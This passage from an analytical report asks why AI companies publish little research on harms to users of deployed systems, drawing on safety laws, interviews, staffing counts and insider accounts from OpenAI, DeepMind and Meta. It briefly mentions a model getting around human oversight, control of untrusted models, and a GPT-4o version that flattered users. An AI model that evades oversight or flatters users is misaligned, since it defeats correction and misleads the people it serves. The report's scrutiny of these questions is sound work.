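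It is also difficult to prove that an AI system caused a harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* explains that people who seek compensation often struggle to show a clear chain of causes, a negligent decision or a specific defect in the product. Researchers have similar trouble. In the OpenAI trial, the heaviest users were lonelier, but it was unclear whether heavy use had made them so. A scientist who wants a clear answer may prefer to test a model before release, when the same test can be repeated a thousand times in an afternoon.

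If victims rarely win, companies have less to fear from lawsuits. But victims often lose for lack of evidence, and a company's own study could supply it. When victims' cases are weak, a company may therefore worry more about publishing its own findings, even as it worries less about harm in general.

Privacy concerns may also lead a company to do fewer studies of its users or to publish only totals. But Anthropic's work with Clio shows that a company can learn a lot from users' conversations without its analysts reading them. Privacy is a better reason for withholding the conversations than for withholding the number of people harmed.

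Finally, companies may concentrate on the research that only they can do. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories with better access to data, computing power and engineers. They argue that universities shouldn't try to compete at the frontier and should instead judge the quality of research and act as a counterweight to private interests. Companies could sensibly study how to train models while universities studied the effects on people. But companies also hold the usage data, so their advantage over universities is at least as great in research on systems in use. That advantage therefore can't explain why they would leave such research to others.

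### What safety laws require before release

Current rules encourage companies to work on catastrophic risk, but they are too recent to explain the imbalance in the published counts. Some also apply after release, so complying with them takes more than testing models before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also have a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

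The law requires disclosure more than testing, and it doesn't specify which tests to run. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

California's law also covers very few of the harms in this debate. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not qualify, and neither would a chatbot that contributed to many separate suicides.

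New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to use outside evaluators, because the final version dropped a requirement for third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute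 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

Both states also require developers to report serious incidents. In New York, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But reporting a known incident takes much less work than searching a million conversations for unnoticed harm.

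The European Union goes further. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models the closest existing parallel to California's law. These rules require developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce major risks from their use, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Separate rules treat hiring tools as high-risk and require their providers to monitor them after sale. This monitoring duty would give companies a legal reason to do deployment-stage research, but it doesn't apply yet. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a November 2025 European Commission proposal to delay parts of the Act, and the amending law that followed in July 2026 postponed the duties for hiring tools to December 2027.

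None of these duties applied in March 2025, when Strauss and colleagues' data end. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August. Companies may have prepared for the laws in advance, but their existing practices may also have influenced the laws. Delaney and colleagues note that by 2024 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published policies on monitoring and managing dangers from their models. California and New York have partly turned this voluntary practice into law.

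### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they imply about companies' unpublished work, about universities, and about accuracy, a safety topic that is also commercially useful.

| Explanation | Unpublished company work | Universities | Research on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | Private findings of harm, or very little research on use | More research on use than companies, where data allow | Companies avoid it, because false answers lead to lawsuits |
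| Usefulness to customers | Plenty on anything that improves the product | Less reason to favour useful topics | Companies do more than universities |
| Priority for catastrophic risk | Mostly on catastrophe, like the published work | Same focus only among academics who share the view | Little |
| Difficulty of proving harm | Little on slow or private harms | Same gaps as companies | More than on slow harms, because answers are easy to check |
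| Users' privacy | Many studies of use, with only totals published | Even less research on use than companies | No effect |
| Advantage in training models | Mostly on models | More research on users than companies | No clear prediction |
| Safety laws | Tests for the risks that the laws name | Little direct effect | Little |

The published counts can test parts of the last two columns. They support usefulness as the explanation for accuracy research, since companies devote about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities do. If fear of lawsuits alone explained the difference, companies would be expected to devote a smaller share than universities, because lawyers have already faced trouble over court cases that chatbots invented. Strauss and colleagues also attribute Google's research on privacy and security to its need to sell secure cloud services, which fits the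 usefulness explanation too.

The results for universities favour explanations that apply to both universities and companies. Strauss and colleagues roughly estimate that the two devote similar shares of their testing papers to issues after release, and Silva and Oduro found hardly any evidence from deployed systems at conferences. If lawsuits were the main reason for the imbalance, universities should devote a noticeably larger share of theirs to such issues. Universities do publish more on medicine and misinformation, but some of that difference is due to hospitals.

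The commercial explanation could still account for the gap at universities in two ways. Academics may want to study systems in use but lack the data because companies keep it secret. Or they may follow the industry's interests, as Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities in their sample, which counts against direct influence through joint papers. But they also point out that researchers constantly move between the two, and an academic who hopes for a job at Google may choose topics with that in mind. Comparing when companies and universities took up each topic would help to show whether academics follow the industry or the reverse.

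Delaney and colleagues' count also helps to compare profit and fear of catastrophe as motives for research. Three of their areas concern models that might work against people: power-seeking, model organisms and the control of untrusted models. Research in these areas offers companies little commercial benefit at present, and it accounts for four of the 80 papers, compared with 31 for human feedback. If companies set priorities only out of fear of catastrophe, one would expect more than four. Yet profit doesn't easily explain the 19 papers on interpretability. Both motives probably matter, to different degrees at different companies.

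The commercial explanation would have stronger support if the share of OpenAI's research that evaluates released systems had fallen as its revenue grew. Strauss and colleagues write that OpenAI's early research included such evaluations, and that its focus later shifted to existential risk and profitable products. But they cite individual papers rather than yearly shares, and OpenAI published its study of emotional dependence in 2025, when it had far more to lose than in its early years.

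The predictions about unpublished work would best separate the explanations, but counting papers can't test them. Fear of publicity is a good explanation if companies have many unpublished findings about harm to users. If they have none, the difficulty of the research, a belief that other risks matter more, or a decision not to look would each be more likely. Researchers would need internal documents, perhaps released through a lawsuit, or testimony from people who have worked at the companies to find out.

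## Interviews, staffing figures and accounts from inside companies

People who have worked at technology companies say their employers avoided or held back research that could embarrass the company, help competitors or strengthen a lawsuit. The most detailed evidence comes from Meta, but it concerns social media and virtual reality rather than AI models. Accounts from AI companies are less detailed, and some describe cuts to the pre-release work that critics say companies favour.

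### Ten interviews about release reports

Reuel and colleagues, who scored developers' release reports, also interviewed ten people for about 30 minutes each in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interviews were anonymous and the paper doesn't name employers, so readers can't tell whether any interviewees worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI.

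The bluntest remarks support the commercial explanation. A US employee of a for-profit company who worked on model design said developers often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee also said bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". A for-profit employee in Canada called the environment a touchy subject and said companies reported nothing about it because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

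The remark about politics adds a motive that neither Strauss and colleagues nor Delaney and colleagues discuss. If companies write less about bias because of who is in government, the decline could reverse after an election, even if commercial pressure keeps growing.

Fear of embarrassment can also encourage testing. One university researcher said companies focus on toxic language because their risk managers understand it, whereas bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. This fits the document scores, which declined less for sensitive content than for bias.

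Other interviewees gave reasons that have little to do with profit. An evaluator at a for-profit company in France said that few meaningful tests exist for most social impacts and that designing new ones takes a very long time. One non-profit lacked the staff, and another struggled to work out its environmental impact because some computing providers won't reveal where their data centres are. Reuel and colleagues conclude that difficulty explains much of the gap on privacy and labour, but not the gap on environmental impact. Their argument is good, because companies that used to publish environmental figures presumably still know how to produce them.

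Reuel and colleagues don't claim that the interviews are representative. They found participants through their own professional contacts, who then suggested others. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation. The guide gave legal risk and reputational harm as examples of barriers, and regulation as an example of an incentive. Some interviewees may therefore have repeated ideas suggested by the questions. The remarks about business metrics and downplaying bias, which are the strongest evidence of a commercial or political motive, came from one person.

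The interviews also concern what developers test and report about a model, not whether they study its users. The interview guide included a question about evaluations that a company had run but not reported. Answers could have helped to distinguish unreported research from research that was never done, but interviewers could skip the question, and the findings don't quote any answers to it.

### 373 safety staff at four companies

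Staff numbers could show a company's priorities even if it publishes nothing. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in March 2026. They made up about 3% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

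The columnist turned to Glass.ai after the companies declined to provide their own figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone doing safety-related work. It counted generously, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that pay for bug reports. But it probably missed some staff, since not everyone describes their job online.

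Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI said the estimate was too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply. Even if the true total were three times the estimate, safety staff would make up about 10% of employees.

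Even an exact total couldn't show whether companies favour research before release, because Glass.ai didn't separate work done before release from work done after it. Its count included people who align models, secure them or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Many jobs also cover both stages. An engineer might build a filter for advice on self-harm before release and then adjust it when users find ways round it. Some of the 373 people counted may do no research.

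### Cuts to work before release

Several accounts from inside companies describe commercial pressure reducing research on pre-deployment risks, which critics say this pressure favours. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and dissolved the team within a year. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 there who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Two months later OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff elsewhere. Fortune (2024) also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had given staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

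These accounts complicate the argument that companies prefer pre-deployment research because it is cheaper. Testing takes time as well as money, so a company racing its competitors may cut both its tests and its studies of users. Commercial pressure could then reduce both kinds of research without changing the balance between them.

Similar accounts come from other companies. In spring 2025 CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, who described a general shift from research to products. Former employees of Meta said its Fundamental AI Research unit had lost staff and computing power to the team that builds Meta's commercial models. They said managers had also given less priority to research with no obvious value to Meta's main business, such as work on drug therapies. Meta replied that its commitment to the unit "remains strong".

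Two researchers who left in early 2026 raised concerns more directly related to users. Zoe Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, warned that the company was designing its models to put engagement ahead of people's welfare, as she said Facebook had done. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and was lead author on the study that searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of harm. In his farewell note, he described constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". As quoted in the Mint column, neither researcher described a company blocking a study. The two resignations also don't show whether the teams that study users have since grown or shrunk, and companies don't publish those numbers.

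### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. The rules made it especially hard to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal commercially valuable methods. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could still contribute to the wider research community.

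The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* the restrictions were meant to protect the company's lead. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a wish to beat OpenAI doesn't obviously explain, since publishing it would embarrass a rival.

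A study showing that Google's chatbot harmed its users would probably face the same obstacles, because it would expose a weakness in a product. But the examples in these reports concern valuable methods and poor performance, and much of that research takes place before release. The rules may therefore have led DeepMind to publish fewer papers without making its research look more tilted towards the pre-release stage.

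The embargo alone can't explain much of the imbalance in Strauss and colleagues' count, which covers more than five years, because a six-month delay would hide only the last six months of sensitive papers. Papers that DeepMind never released would matter more, but nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

Secrecy may also make it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where researchers work, estimates that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. If so, openness benefits a company more than the commercial explanation implies. But current and former staff also told Nolan about low morale, rivals'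 cash offers, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public, so the effect of the rules alone is unclear.

Staff say that since 2025 DeepMind has concentrated more on improving and selling Gemini, Google's main AI model, and less on open-ended science. In August 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman. Zeki's figures don't separate safety researchers from others, so they can't show how these changes have affected research on users.

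### OpenAI's economists

The case at an AI company that most closely fits the criticism concerns jobs. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

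OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Both claims could be true, since a team can take on more subjects and still find it harder to publish bad news about one of them.

The way OpenAI organised the team gives some reason for concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, managed the research and reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who also wrote OpenAI's call for national AI rules. Lehane, whose job is to defend the company's interests, therefore had authority over research on whether its products put people out of work. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Even if that finding is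 correct, it could mislead readers if OpenAI held back less welcome ones.

The many news stories about the dispute all rely on one *Wired* report, which had four sources. Nobody has published the research that OpenAI allegedly withheld, so outsiders can't judge whether it was sound. Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team, gave the allegation some support when he left in 2024, saying that the limits on publishing had "become too much". But he explained that OpenAI was now so prominent that many people reviewed its work from different angles. Ordinary caution could cause that kind of delay even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

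### What Meta's researchers could ask

Meta's case is better documented because it has led to a lawsuit and a Senate hearing. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a filing by US school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. The filing cites internal documents about Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. The people who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and didn't publish the results. One employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves.

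Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, though researchers usually respond to a flawed study of an important question by running a better one. Such studies do have a weakness. Participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better and then say that they do. According to the filing, Meta internally blamed the "existing media narrative" for tainting the findings, which may refer to this problem, but staff privately told Meta's head of public policy that the conclusions were valid.

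Meta disputes the school districts' account of the documents and says the districts quoted them selectively. The documents were not public when the allegations appeared in November 2025, and Meta opposed their release.

Meta allegedly looked for harm in Project Mercury, found it and did not disclose it. Former employees have also accused the company of trying to avoid such research. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025), who was a researcher at Meta for six years, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, disclosed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021. He said that researchers on sensitive subjects then had to show lawyers their plans, data and reports at every stage.

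Sattizahn later studied people who used Meta's virtual reality headsets. In one study, 44% said they had experienced harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Women were more likely than men to say that harm in virtual reality had caused them anxiety or stress (47% compared with 23%). He said Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

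Other researchers describe similar limits. Cayce Savage, who led Meta's research on young people's safety in virtual reality, told the senators that the company was uninterested in listening to its users (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). A letter to Meta from Senator Blackburn's office quotes guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

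Meta rejected the allegations. It denied that lawyers edit results, and said it had never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. One dispute concerned an interview in Germany in which a family described sexual approaches to a child. Meta said privacy law required it to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

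In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn answers that the child's mother had given consent and that lawyers had edited nearly all of his reports since 2021. He also says that he and the other five researchers who came forward had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. He accuses Meta of designing studies to avoid the worst findings, not of doing no research. The figure of 180 doesn't show whether he is right, because it leaves out the studies Meta refused and the questions it removed from those it approved.

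If these accounts are accurate, Meta's lawyers treated knowledge of harm as a danger in itself, as the legal explanation predicts. The six researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, so their accounts are much stronger evidence of a motive than an anonymous remark in an interview.

### From social media to AI models

None of the Meta studies described here tested an AI chatbot. Sattizahn extends his criticism to Meta's AI products in one sentence of his statement, but gives no example, and he left the company in 2024. The evidence can apply to AI only if AI companies, or Meta's own AI teams, are in a similar position.

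Sattizahn says that Meta operates much like a single company, with staff who work across its products, so its lawyers may well treat a study of lonely chatbot users as they treated his studies of headsets. OpenAI faces lawsuits over suicides, much as Meta faces them over teenagers' mental health, so a cautious lawyer at either company could give the same advice.

The business models differ, though. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it earns less when people spend less time on Facebook. A chatbot company that charges a monthly fee earns the same from someone who talks for ten minutes a day as from someone who talks for three hours, and it spends more on computing power for the second person. It may still want people to feel attached enough to keep paying, and a free chatbot with adverts would have much the same incentives as Facebook.

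Meta also tightened its rules after a damaging leak and years of public criticism. AI companies may tighten theirs too as lawsuits against them accumulate, so their earlier openness may not last. The Meta evidence makes it plausible that an AI company would suppress research on its users, but doesn't show that one has.

### Unflattering findings that companies published

Some companies have published findings that made their products look bad. OpenAI admitted that releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users had been "the wrong call". But users had already complained, so staying silent would have done little to protect the company.

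A better test is whether a company has disclosed a problem that outsiders couldn't have found themselves. Anthropic did so in its study of Claude conversations, and OpenAI and MIT did so in their study of ChatGPT's heaviest users.

These studies rule out the strongest version of the commercial explanation, that fear of lawsuits always stops companies from publishing damaging results. They are compatible with a weaker version, that a company publishes moderately bad results to gain a reputation for honesty and withholds the worst. OpenAI published its study of emotional dependence in the same year that its economists complained about limits on their work, so a company may also be open about one kind of harm and guarded about another.

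Reuel and colleagues found that 13% of the evaluation results in developers' own reports appeared after the model's release, and that these later reports tended to be more thorough. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model. By then, many people who might have wanted the results had already chosen a model.

### How many hidden studies would explain the gap

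These cases can show that a motive affected a particular decision, but not how often it did so. We can at least estimate how much hidden research it would take to explain the published imbalance. By the earlier calculation from Strauss and colleagues' data, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers (12%) dealt with high-risk areas, compared with 19% for universities. The companies would match the universities if

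(32 + hidden papers) ÷ (255 + hidden papers) = 19%

which gives about 20 hidden papers, or less than one per company per year. That is a small number. Meta says it approved almost 180 internal studies of safety and well-being for virtual reality alone, though many internal studies are probably much smaller than a research paper.

The companies would need to be hiding far more studies for research on systems in use to be a large part of the total. If such research makes up 5% to 12% of their safety papers, as the rough estimate for testing papers suggested, it would take about 80 to 110 more hidden studies to bring its share to a third. Nobody has documented anything close to that number for AI models.

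The known cases are also a poor sample. We hear about suppressed research when someone resigns, talks to a journalist or sues. When nobody does, we can't tell whether the company suppresses nothing or its staff keep quiet. Former employees may have grievances, and companies have an interest in denying what they say.

Companies' own records of proposed studies would be much more informative. For each kind of research, one could calculate

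refusal rate = studies refused ÷ studies proposed

If a company refused 40% of proposed studies of its users and 5% of proposed studies of its unreleased models, that would be good evidence that it discouraged research on users. The true effect could be larger, because researchers soon stop proposing studies they expect their managers to reject. A Meta researcher who knew she couldn't ask teenagers about dieting would have had little reason to propose a study of eating disorders.

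A company is unlikely to publish such records, but they could emerge in court, as the documents about Project Mercury did. The families suing OpenAI could ask for similar records about ChatGPT.
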